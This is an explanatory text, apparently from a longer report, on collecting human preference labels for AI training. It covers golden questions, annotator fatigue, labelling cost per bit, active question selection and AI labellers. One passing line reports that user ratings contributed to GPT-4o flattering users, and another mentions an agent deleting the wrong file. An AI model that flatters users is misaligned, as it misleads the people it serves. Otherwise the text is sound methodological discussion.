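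They also argue that a golden question needs a clear answer and should look like any other item. To find such questions, they run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and pick those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's preference matched the human label for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

They tested these questions on 90 paid annotators and compared them with the usual survey check, an inserted instruction such as "Please select the first option". People who got all the golden questions right did better on the other items than people who missed one. The gap was wider than with the inserted instructions, which an annotator can spot while skimming.

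An annotator who skims may do well on the clearest pairs and badly on those where a fluent answer hides a factual error. Developers can make harder golden questions by planting errors themselves, since they then know the right answer. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) added fake errors to earlier annotators' lists of translation errors, which other people were reviewing. On average the reviewers removed most of the fake errors, but a minority often left them in. A developer could use the same test to choose reviewers.

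Answering privately before any discussion also transfers, though not to every label. If ten people each spend a minute judging a pair, seven and a half minutes discussing it and a minute judging it again, the pair takes 95 minutes of paid time, compared with about one minute for an ordinary label. That is too much for 100,000 comparisons but reasonable for the few dozen pairs that will become golden questions or examples in the guidelines. The developer should keep both sets of answers, because ten matching answers after a discussion may reflect one persuasive argument.

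### When there is no outcome to score against

The reef researchers could check estimates against divers' later counts of the starfish. Hemming and colleagues explain that structured protocols ask only about facts because people often use expert judgments as if they were measured data. Annotators also judge matters of taste, and nobody can check whether the first goldfish poem is better than the second. The answer to a golden question about taste is therefore based on people's opinions, whether it comes from the developer's staff, a majority of annotators or a reward model trained on earlier annotators' judgments.

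Scoring people against such answers rewards conformity. Suppose 30% of parents like loose, funny poems and the rest prefer neat rhymes. The publisher writes 20 golden questions, takes the majority's answer as correct, and sets a pass mark of 16. If five of the questions depend on this preference, parents in the minority who answer honestly can score at most 15, so they fail however carefully they read. The publisher then collects labels from the parents who passed, finds high agreement, and has no record that anybody wanted funny poems.

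Weighting can also reduce the influence of people with minority views, because their low scores look the same as those of careless people. Liu and colleagues avoid questions on which people split, where it is hard to tell a thoughtful answer from a random one. This protects some dissenters, but their method uses a reward model to find clear questions, so it can still penalise people whose tastes the model never learned.

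Such screening may not make labels much more consistent. For InstructGPT, OpenAI selected the contractors who produced training labels partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened group did, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The safest golden questions test the parts of a judgment that have a factual answer. A publisher can check whether annotators notice that a poem has the wrong number of lines, or that the goldfish has turned into a hamster halfway through. Passing shows that an annotator reads carefully, and careful readers can disagree about the poems without losing pay or having their answers count for less. A developer can also repeat a question later to see whether a person gives the same answer, which tests attention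 without requiring agreement with anyone else.

Some preferences do have observable outcomes. If the publisher can observe which poems children ask to hear again, it can score teachers' predictions using Cooke's method and give the better predictors more weight. But this would favor teachers who are good at predicting what children ask for, which may differ from what the publisher wants children to read. User ratings were also observable outcomes, and they contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

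## Setting the workload

An annotator who passes a screening test in the morning may be skimming by late afternoon, so the developer also has to decide how many items to assign and for how long. If accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.70 over a shift, the formula for bits per answer gives 0.12 bits per comparison instead of 0.36, and the developer pays the same wage for a third of the information.

Nobody has shown that the quality of preference annotators' work declines this much. Survey researchers have studied tired respondents for decades, and their results depend heavily on the task. People's answers often get worse during long interviews about their households, but much less so when they choose between one pair of options after another.

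### What tired or bored people do

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick used the word satisficing to describe how many survey respondents give an answer good enough to get past the question, without making the effort a careful answer needs. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) lists the three things Krosnick thought encourage it: a difficult task, low ability and weak motivation.

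In its mild form, people think about the question but stop early or rely on whatever comes to mind first. In its strong form, they don't think about it at all. The signs include picking the first option that seems reasonable, agreeing with every statement, giving everything in a list the same rating (known as straight-lining), answering "don't know", and writing shorter comments.

In preference labelling, a mild satisficer might read the opening lines of both replies and pick the smoother one, while a strong satisficer might click left every time. If the software decides at random which reply goes on the left, an auditor can catch the strong satisficer by looking for long runs of left clicks, because an honest annotator's clicks should look like coin flips. Over a day of 480 comparisons, an honest annotator has about a one in five chance of clicking left ten times in a row at some point,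 even though any given ten clicks have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all falling on the left. Fifteen in a row is a better threshold, because honest annotators would reach it on fewer than 1% of days. This check won't catch the annotator who skims, whose labels will favour fluent replies.

### Long surveys

In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Of those told 10 minutes, 75% started it, compared with 65% for 20 minutes and 62% for 30. The researchers also shuffled the blocks of questions so that the same question came early for some people and late for others. Otherwise, late questions might have got worse answers just because they were duller. People answered late questions faster, with shorter and more uniform answers, and Revilla and Hoehne (2020) note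 that people also skipped more of them.

Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, did something similar with about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi, in interviews that took about two and a half hours. After a fixed opening, three groups of questions came in one of six random orders, which moved a given question by up to about half an hour. When people were asked to list things freely, such as money they had given to others, an extra hour of interview reduced the number of things they listed by 26% to 64% in four of five categories. When interviewers went through a fixed list instead, the chance of reporting an item fell by 10% to 19% in four of nine categories, with no clear change in the rest. Reported spending on food fell by 25%. These hourly figures extrapolate from shifts of about half an hour at most.

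People may give shorter answers because they have learned that saying "no" avoids follow-up questions. Jeong and colleagues could partly test this because they also phoned some of the same people every two months, for 30 to 40 minutes. They began shuffling the order of the phone questions only after about eight rounds in Liberia and eleven in Malawi. By then, anyone who wanted to avoid follow-ups knew how, and could have done so from the start of each call. People still reported less as the call went on, which points to mental strain. But they also reported fewer things that are hard to forget, so some were probably trying to shorten the interview.

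Other experiments also found that delaying questions lowers the quality of answers. IFPRI's *Does Survey Duration Affect Data Quality* (2026) cites one in which a 15-minute delay reduced the variety of foods people reported eating by 8% to 17%. In *Data Quality in telephone surveys and the effect of questionnaire length*, Roberts and Eva found that later answers were of lower quality in interviews of 30 to 60 minutes in four European countries.

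But the effect does not always appear. Hanson and colleagues sent 4,000 Austrian households either the full European Social Survey, estimated to take 50 minutes, or a 35-minute version with 92 fewer questions. The response rate was 34% for the long version and 38% for the short one. Of the 121 questions put to everyone in both versions, respondents skipped an average of 3.4 in the long one and 3.2 in the short one. In a set of 21 items near the end, those who took the long version straight-lined no more than those who took the short one. Jeong and colleagues also mention an experiment by Laajaj and Macours that found no effect of survey time among Kenyan farmers.

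### One choice after another

A pairwise comparison has more in common with a conjoint task, in which people choose between two options described by a table of features. In 2015, political scientists showed 30 pairs of imaginary presidential candidates to each of 4,921 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs. The tables listed 4 to 20 features, always including party and education. If people stopped paying attention, those two should have influenced their choices less.

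A candidate's party shifted the chance of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first task, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. Education shifted it by 19, 15 and 14 points. Most of this small decline came between the first and second tasks, and the effects changed little over the next 28. The same pattern appeared among 1,613 people from a commercial survey panel.

In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) looked for fatigue in five transport surveys from four countries. About 7,200 people made between 8 and 16 choices each, for example between a toll road and a slower free one. With two options, their basic model is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores multiplied by a number called the scale. If the difference is 0.8, a scale of 1 gives a 69% chance of choosing the better option, and a scale of 0.5 gives 60%. If people make more mistakes as they tire,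 the scale should fall.

None of the five surveys showed a general decline in consistency, and in several of them people became more consistent as they went along. Each person saw the tasks in a different random order, so the later ones were not easier. The result contradicts a much-cited 1994 paper by Daly and Mark Bradley, which found that consistency fell over as many as 16 choices. That finding came from a single survey, and Hess and colleagues suspect that many of the later studies of fatigue did not randomise the order.

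### Why the results differ

People can shorten a household interview by reporting less. Someone who leaves out a gift of money, for example, avoids several follow-up questions. In a choice task, picking either candidate takes one click, so a tired person can save effort only by thinking less about the comparison. Preference labelling works the same way unless the developer also asks for written reasons, which annotators can shorten.

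The choice studies were also short. Jeong and colleagues' first shuffled questions came after about 80 minutes, when most people in a choice survey have already finished. Thirty comparisons at 56 seconds each, the pace of He and colleagues' annotators, take 28 minutes. At the 419 seconds that CH-Wang and colleagues measured for pairs of long answers, the same thirty would take three and a half hours. A limit on the number of items is therefore of little use unless the developer also knows how long each one takes.

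Practice can hide fatigue for a while. Hess and colleagues review studies in which people became more consistent over the first six or nine tasks and less consistent after that. In one study with 96 tasks, consistency also rose before it fell. An annotator learning new guidelines may likewise improve for an hour and then decline. But the phone interviews in Liberia and Malawi show that familiarity with the questions does not prevent fatigue.

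The good results from choice tasks could also come from people thinking less, because the results measure how predictable choices are. Someone who starts out weighing time, cost and reliability but ends up always taking the cheaper route will look more consistent by the end. In Hess and colleagues' Danish survey, one group chose the left-hand option so often in the first task that travel time had no significant effect on their choices, yet the model predicted that task better than later ones. This is less of a concern for the presidential candidates, because features such as age and policy positions also kept their influence. An auditor should still not treat rising consistency as proof that annotators are alert.

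Pay probably matters too. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $1.25 and had plenty of experience with surveys. Every Austrian household received €5 in advance and a voucher later.

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an experiment with 307 participants in which clear rules and higher pay both improved performance in a labelling task. This result does not show whether higher pay slows the decline in performance over a long session.

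### What is known about annotators

Published measurements of fatigue in preference labelling are very hard to find. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argued in a 2024 position paper that survey methodology can improve training data, but most experiments in this line of work concern labels for single items, such as whether a post is hateful.

Those labels depend on how developers collect them. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators' labels differed significantly depending on whether two questions about a post appeared on one screen or two. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024) reports that annotators' judgments changed with the order in which they saw the items. Even so, *Who and What?* (2026), a detailed analysis of why annotators differ over offensive language, leaves out both the order of items and how consistent annotators are with themselves.

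The order in which annotators see items can affect their ratings even when they aren't tired. For example, a mediocre poem looks good after ten dreadful ones. Pairwise comparisons partly protect against this, because an annotator whose standards have slipped still judges both poems by the same standards. But they don't help if the annotator starts to value different things, such as brevity at the end of a long day.

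Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work could cause shifts of this second kind. Suppose that fresh annotators are evenly split between a warm reply and a plain one, but strained annotators choose the warm one 70% of the time. If a quarter of the labels come from strained annotators, 55% of all labels favour the warm reply. The Bradley–Terry model then gives it an advantage of 0.2 points, and more labels collected under the same conditions will only make the model surer of it. (The percentages are invented.)

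The paper offers a hypothesis, five testable predictions and a plan for an audit, but reports no measured effect. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, though Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these workers may also rank ordinary replies. They add that preference datasets usually lack records of time on task, breaks or workload, so outsiders cannot check. A developer can record all three at almost no cost.

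Another response to fatigue is to ask people for fewer labels. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) does this for people who label how excited they felt while playing a video game, which normally means reviewing the whole recording. Its program predicts where a player's excitement changed sharply, asks the player to label only those moments, and fills in the rest. In a study with 25 participants, this lowered mental and physical workload and raised confidence, and the team detected no loss of quality. It saved time only under some conditions.

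A developer could try the same approach on long records of an AI agent at work, by asking annotators about the steps that seem to have gone right or wrong. But unlike players, who know how they felt, annotators shown only selected steps cannot know what the program left out. If the program misses the step where the agent deleted the wrong file, nobody will label that step, so some annotators should still read whole records.

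### When another hour stops paying

Suppose an annotator earns $20 an hour and judges 60 pairs in that time, and each session costs another $30 for warm-up, checking and administration. Accuracy starts at 84% and falls by two percentage points an hour. These figures are invented, and a developer would replace them with measurements from a pilot.

| Hour | Accuracy | Bits in that hour | Cost per bit in that hour | Cost per bit for the session so far |
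|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 21.9 | $0.91 | $2.28 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 19.2 | $1.04 | $1.70 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 16.7 | $1.20 | $1.56 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 14.4 | $1.39 | $1.52 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 12.3 | $1.63 | $1.54 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 10.4 | $1.92 | $1.58 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 8.7 | $2.31 | $1.64 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 7.1 | $2.81 | $1.72 |

The last column includes the $30, which the fourth column leaves out. Another hour is worth buying as long as it costs less per bit than the session's average so far, because it then lowers that average. After three hours the average is $1.56 per bit and the next hour costs $1.39 per bit, so the session should continue. The hour after that costs $1.63 per bit, which is above the four-hour average of $1.52, so the developer should stop after four hours and spend the money on a fresh session.

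The best session length depends on the cost of starting a session. If that cost is $5 instead of $30, two hours is best, and if it is $60, five hours is best. Any length from three to six hours comes within 4% of the lowest cost per bit, but an eight-hour shift costs 13% more than the lowest.

The rule assumes that the developer can get a fresh session, either from the same person tomorrow or from someone else today. If only one specialist is available and the deadline is close, the fifth hour may still be worth paying for. The table also treats every mistake as random noise. If tired annotators all start to prefer the shorter reply, their late labels add a bias that cost per bit doesn't measure, and the developer should end sessions sooner.

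### Arranging the shift

Paid breaks could be worth their cost. In the example, a half-hour break after the fourth hour costs $10. If it restores accuracy to 0.80, and the decline then resumes at the same rate, the next four hours yield 53.8 bits instead of 38.5. The extra bits cost $0.65 each, less than those from any hour of work in the table. How much accuracy a break restores has to be measured in the pilot. Splitting the work over separate sessions can also reduce participation. Hanson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single 30-minute survey got a higher response rate than the same survey in two 15-minute parts, although paid annotators are more likely to come back.

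Items should appear in a different random order for each annotator. If every medical question comes in the last hour, when annotators are tired, the model will learn medicine from the worst labels. Randomly placing each reply on the left or right also turns a habit of clicking left into noise rather than bias. A few practice pairs at the start would keep annotators' odd first judgments out of the data.

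To check whether accuracy is falling, the developer can run a small pilot in which two annotators judge the same 200 pairs during their first hour, and two judge another 200 during their last. At an accuracy of 0.84 they should agree on 73% of pairs, and at 0.70 on 58%. This gap is about three times its standard error, so the pilot would probably detect it. A fall from 0.84 to 0.82 lowers agreement by less than three points. The pilot can't rule out a fall that small, because detecting it would take about 2,400 pairs in each group.

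Golden questions spread through the shift help catch shortcuts that tired annotators share, which agreement rates miss. Showing a person the same pair early and late in the shift also checks that person's consistency, though a changed answer may mean only that the preference was never firm.

A "cannot tell" button gives tired annotators an alternative to guessing. An annotator who guesses on 41% of pairs and is right on 84% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 0.70, so each label carries 0.12 bits. If the same annotator pressed the button instead of guessing, the remaining 59% of pairs would carry 0.36 bits each, or about 0.21 bits per pair shown. This is nearly double the original figure because the developer can exclude the pairs on which the annotator would have guessed.

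Annotators can also use the button to avoid effort, as survey respondents do with "don't know". On these figures, it would still beat forced guessing until annotators pressed it on about two thirds of pairs. But the pairs they skip will tend to be the hard ones, so the developer should pass those to a fresh annotator rather than drop them. The form also needs a separate button for "equally good", because judging two poems equally good is different from being unable to judge them.

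## Spending the budget on questions, people and AI labellers

If one annotator cannot judge a pair of responses, the pair can go to another annotator, a specialist or an AI labeller. One label from a specialist can cost as much as ten thousand from a language model, so a developer has to decide which questions are worth a person's time and which person should answer them.

### What a label costs

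Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid six German speakers £9 an hour to judge whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. They recruited the annotators through Prolific, a site that finds people for research. The labels cost $416 in total, a quarter of which was Prolific's fee. The annotators labelled 5,000 comments and made about 8,150 judgments, because several people judged each of 1,200 comments.

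In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowd workers marked the opinions in each text. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators compared pairs of answers, and each pair took them between ten seconds and five minutes.

Prices for specialists are harder to find. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce AI training data, said in October 2025 that these professionals earned more than $85 an hour on average. At that wage, comparing two long answers costs about $10 if it takes the 419 seconds that CH-Wang and colleagues measured.

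| Who labels | What they judge | Price per label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Short comments | $0.05 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Crowd workers | Opinions in a text | $0.18 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| Trained annotators | Pairs of answers | $0.10 to $0.70 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
| Specialists | Pairs of long answers | $10 | Calculated from Mercor's average wage |
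| GPT-5.2 | Short comments | $0.001 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Opinions in a text | $0.36 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |

AI labels can be expensive. In this estimate, a label from GPT-5.2 Pro costs over 300 times as much as one from GPT-5.2, partly because OpenAI charges more for Pro and partly because the estimate allows it about 10,000 tokens per text.

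If a specialist on $85 an hour and an annotator on $20 take equally long per answer, the specialist has to convey 4.25 times as much information per answer to be worth the higher pay. A specialist who is right 95% of the time conveys 0.71 bits per answer, so the ordinary annotator is the better buy if they are right more than about 74% of the time. Many people would fall below that on legal contracts.

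The price per label also doesn't reflect delays. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes vendors who are short of workers and serve their largest customers first, and buyers who have to book mathematics and programming work weeks ahead. Preference labels work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so labels that arrive late may be for answers from a model the developer no longer uses.

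For a small model, labels cost far more than computing. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a chip that rents for $1.75 an hour. At the paper's prices, labelling those examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with people and $10 to $100 with a language model.

At the largest developers, computing costs more than labelling. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the labelling company Surge AI had over $1 billion in revenue in 2024, and its rival Scale AI had $870 million. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computing that year. The labelling companies also sell data other than preferences. Lambert notes that nobody outside the developers knows how much of the latest models' preference data comes from people and how much from AI.

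### Twenty-six thousand labels for $34

Hakimi and colleagues also gave their task to GPT-5.2, which labelled 25,974 comments for $28 after a cheaper model had picked out the comments about immigration for $6.14. The team then trained four kinds of small classifier on each set of labels and tested them on comments that several people had judged. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier catches hostile comments without flagging harmless ones.

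With 3,800 labels, switching from human labels to GPT-5.2's changed three classifiers' scores by at most 0.004 and raised the fourth's by 0.034. With 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, three classifiers beat their human-trained versions by 0.024 to 0.045, and one scored 0.022 lower. The 3,800 human labels cost $316.

The result depended on how the team worded the question. They first asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed those groups negatively. When they asked GPT-5.2 a single question instead, the classifiers trained on 3,800 labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower. The single question led GPT-5.2 to flag comments that merely mentioned immigration and had a negative tone.

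The cheap labels also made the classifiers' errors harder to find. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11% to 30% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. A moderator who reviews only low-confidence predictions would miss more of the errors.

This task had a written definition, and people still supplied the answers for the test. The result is good evidence that a language model can apply a stated rule about as well as a crowd worker, but weaker evidence that it can match one on matters of taste.

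### Choosing the next question

Whoever answers, some questions are worth more than others. Suppose a developer has several hypotheses about what a person wants, and each gives a probability that the person will pick answer A. The value of asking is

expected information gain = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the developer knew which hypothesis was true. Their difference is the mutual information between the answer and the hypotheses.

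Suppose a publisher either loves rhyme or hates it, and both are equally likely. The developer asks the publisher to choose between a rhymed poem and an unrhymed one. A publisher who loves rhyme would choose the rhymed poem with probability 0.9, and one who hates it would do so with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If the developer already knew the publisher's taste, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, so the question yields 0.53 bits of information about that taste.

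If the developer instead offers two rhymed poems of similar quality, both hypotheses predict 0.5. The average prediction again has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each hypothesis's own prediction, so the answer gives no information about which hypothesis is right. A developer who looked only for unpredictable answers would rate the two questions equally.

A question also becomes less useful once somebody has answered it. If the publisher picks the rhymed poem, the first hypothesis rises to 90%, and a second question of the same kind yields only 0.21 bits, so it may be better to ask about dead pets next. Time matters too, since a 0.21-bit question that takes one minute yields more information per minute than a 0.53-bit question that takes five.

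No one can list every hypothesis about what a person prefers, so developers often train several reward models and treat each as a hypothesis. The best questions are those for which the models make confident but conflicting predictions. However, if every model predicts that people prefer long answers, no question about length will seem worth asking.

### What choosing questions has saved

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) estimated how uncertain the last-layer parameters of a single small reward model were. For each prompt, their program paired a promising answer with a rival chosen partly for its strength and partly because the outcome of the comparison was uncertain.

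After 1,400 chosen comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7% of new preferences correctly, against 56.1% when the program picked answers at random. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, though from a single run. Every version trained on 1,400 chosen comparisons did better than the random method with 3,500, which suggests that choosing comparisons can cut the number needed by more than half. But the best version in the longer run chose rival answers for strength alone, while choosing them for uncertainty alone gave 58.7%. All the labels came from another reward model rather than from people.

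*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger saving in labels. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and a program picked two answers for comparison. The two best selection methods favoured pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs beat models fine-tuned on 60,000 random ones. Reward models gained less, needing about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset. Here too the labels came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how many human labels a developer would save.

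These results suggest that the most informative questions may not make the best training data. Picking the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes raised the fine-tuned models' average score by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random choice. The two methods that looked for large gaps between the answers in a pair raised it by 0.127 and 0.120. A larger gain, 0.137, came from a method that asked for no judgments and assumed that a model with 32 billion parameters always writes a better answer than one with 0.6 billion.

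On these benchmarks, fine-tuning seems to have benefited mostly from clear examples of good and bad answers, and very little from information about what anyone prefers. Reward models, however, improved by only 0.100 with the method that used no judgments, compared with 0.278 for random pairs.

Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of choosing which comments to label, including one that uses the formula for expected information gain. None reliably beat random choice, perhaps because the team had already filtered out off-topic comments. A developer should therefore test any method of choosing questions against random choice on its own task. The developer needs some random pairs anyway, because a test made only of specially chosen pairs misrepresents how well the model will do on ordinary ones.

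### Questions written by a language model

Choosing from a pool of pairs limits the developer to comparisons that somebody has already prepared. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had a language model interview people, writing its own questions as it went. It asked open or yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases, on subjects such as what people like to read and when stealing is acceptable. The answers often predicted people's choices better than instructions they wrote or examples they labelled. People also found the interviews less work and said the questions raised points they had not thought of.

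A ten-minute interview takes as long as about 11 comparisons at 56 seconds each, which together carry 3.9 bits. If people describe their own choices correctly 90% of the time, each stated choice carries 0.53 bits, so the interview yields more information than the comparisons once it covers eight of the publisher's 20 choices.

Anthropic has used the method on a large scale. In December 2025 it published results from Claude's interviews with 1,250 professionals about AI in their work, and in 2026 it published a study of what about 81,000 Claude users want from AI. At ten minutes each, 81,000 interviews would take one human interviewer 13,500 hours. Interviewees still have to give their time, and volunteers who already use Claude may want different things from everyone else. Both studies gathered opinions about AI, which a developer would have to turn into rules or labels before using them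 to train a model.

### What AI labellers can add

A year after Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one summarisation model with AI labels and another with human labels (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023). People preferred the summaries from the model trained with AI labels to those from a model without this training 71% of the time. For the model trained with human labels, the figure was 73%. According to Lambert, many teams new to preference training now skip human labels altogether.

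The main objection to AI labellers is that their labels add no information about what the publisher wants beyond what is already in the model and its instructions. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because the labels depend only on the model's training, its instructions and chance. For example, if neither the model nor the instructions indicate whether this publisher lets goldfish die, we can't find out by generating a million labels.

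An experiment by Liu, Zeng and colleagues seems to support this. They tried to improve a reward model with extra pairs from public datasets, and compared ways of checking the pairs' labels. The average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models checked the labels alone, which may be chance, and by 2.3 points when people checked them. It rose by 0.9 points when the language models could also see similar pairs that people had labelled, which gave them new information.

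But the annotators had help from search engines, language models and a detailed protocol. In a second test, annotators with this help raised the score by 3.2 points, while those who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4. Much of what the annotators with help contributed may therefore have been checked facts and working code, which a language model with the same tools could also supply.

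*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human-labelled pairs, priced at $1.30 each, with pairs that language models had both written and labelled, priced at one or two cents each. At equal cost, nearly all the benefit of the AI-made pairs came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. Human labels made little difference on helpfulness until spending reached $13,000, when they overtook the AI-made data for two of three models. On summaries, human labels never caught up. Splitting the money between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

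We would expect this levelling-off if the objection is right, because every additional label came from the same labeller. The comparison is less informative about summaries, because the human-labelled summaries dated from 2020 while the AI-made ones came from a much newer model, and the models in training learned to imitate whichever summaries the labeller had preferred. Another limitation is that a language model judged the results.

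The objection is correct, but it matters less than it seems, because most labels apply knowledge that somebody already has. A new reward model lacks this knowledge, and labels are a cheap way to transfer it. If the publisher's editor writes down the 20 choices, an AI labeller can apply them to 100,000 pairs in a day. The labels will contain no more information about the house style than the list does, but the reward model can learn from them. Adding examples to the list may help too, although the survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) warns that examples can push a model towards labels like the ones it has just seen.

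AI labellers are also consistent. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on over 90% of pairs, compared with almost 80% for people. The agreement formula would convert 90% agreement into 0.70 bits per label, which is too high because language models share many of their errors. Consistency is useful when the labeller is right, but a consistent labeller that is wrong repeats its mistake on every similar pair.

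### Sending the hard items to people

If AI labellers handle the pairs they understand, people can concentrate on the rest. The difficulty is telling which pairs those are.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on the labels. They kept the labels that the reward model strongly agreed with, flipped those it strongly disagreed with, and used human labels where it disagreed less strongly. They then retrained the reward model, counting each human label four times, and repeated the process.

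On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% when humans labelled 6% of the pairs. The same number of human labels on random pairs produced about a sixteenth of that gain.

The 6% is probably too optimistic, because the experiment collected no new human labels. The team trained a reward model on the dataset's existing labels, then flipped the 25% that didn't match its predictions. These altered labels served both as the human answers and as the answer key for the test. Another reward model could probably predict them more easily than it could predict real people's answers.

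*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes sending experts the items on which different language models disagree and using the experts' feedback to revise the models' instructions, so that one expert answer can correct many labels.

Routing by disagreement misses the errors that models share. Hakimi and colleagues tested two language models, each with two variations in how they asked the questions or ran the model. All four combinations flagged more of the comments about border control than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Routing by disagreement would have left many of those comments to the models. Some human labels should therefore go to randomly chosen pairs on which the models agree. If the models share an error on 5% of those pairs, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one such error.

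### Three plans compared

Suppose the publisher has 20,000 pairs of poems and up to $10,000 to spend on labelling them. A human label costs $0.50 and is right 84% of the time. An AI label costs $0.01. The AI labeller is right 95% of the time on 16,000 familiar pairs. The other 4,000 depend on the publisher's unusual tastes, and on those it is right only 50% of the time. The accuracies and the split are invented, but the prices are within the ranges the papers report.

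The table shows both everything the labels would add to a reward model that starts with no information about the pairs, and the part of this that the AI labeller lacked. By the second measure, a human label adds the full 0.36 bits on an unfamiliar pair but only 0.075 bits on a familiar one, assuming the human's and the AI labeller's errors are independent.

| Plan | Cost | Bits in the labels | Cost per bit | Bits new to the AI labeller | Cost per new bit |
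|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People label every pair | $10,000 | 7,200 | $1.39 | 2,640 | $3.79 |
| The AI labeller does every pair | $200 | 11,400 | $0.02 | 0 | – |
| The AI labeller does every pair, and people relabel the 4,000 unfamiliar ones | $2,200 | 12,840 | $0.17 | 1,440 | $1.53 |

The point of collecting preferences is to learn the publisher's unusual tastes. Using only the AI labeller gives no information about those tastes, even though it is by far the best plan by the ordinary cost per bit. When people label everything, they spend four fifths of their time on pairs that the AI labeller could mostly have handled.

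The mixed plan collects less new information than the all-human plan but leaves $7,800 unspent. If more poems are available, that is enough to find and label about 14,000 more unfamiliar pairs, which would add about 5,100 bits.

The mixed plan's advantage depends on finding the unfamiliar pairs. If only half of the 4,000 pairs sent to people are unfamiliar, the plan costs $2.53 per new bit. If the router does no better than chance, the plan costs $4.17 per new bit, which is more than having people label everything. The AI labeller's labels for unfamiliar pairs may also be biased, for example towards solemn poems, so the developer should leave those labels out of training.

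A pilot can replace the invented figures. For $500, two people can each label the same 500 random pairs. Their agreement with each other gives an estimate of their accuracy, and their disagreements with the AI labeller show which subjects it gets wrong and whether it is less confident when it is wrong.

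## Checking whether the answers reflect preferences

Two people who label the same 500 pairs of poems may disagree because neither has a preference, but we can't tell this from their agreement rate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that developers have spent years improving how they combine labels but have hardly checked whether the labels record preferences.

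### Four kinds of answer

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and answers only because the form requires it. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording might have produced a different answer. A measurement artifact comes from the task, as when an annotator misreads the scale or skips reading the reply. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings, and it predicts what the person chooses.

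Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling these apart by asking the same person twice and changing one thing. Repeating an item later reveals non-attitudes, rewording it reveals constructed preferences, and swapping the order of two answers reveals people who click without reading. A developer can also check whether someone answers consistently across several items about the same value. These checks don't detect when two annotators understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as comforting, because each will answer consistently.

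The repeated items come from PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). People scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

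The team based these classifications largely on content. They could think of no reason to care about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases of generic small talk as non-attitudes. But PRISM showed people up to four replies side by side, and the same greeting could appear with different replies each time. Someone might score a plain "Hi there!" 100 beside three error messages and 10 beside three warmer greetings. That person would have a stable ranking of greetings, which a pairwise comparison would record.

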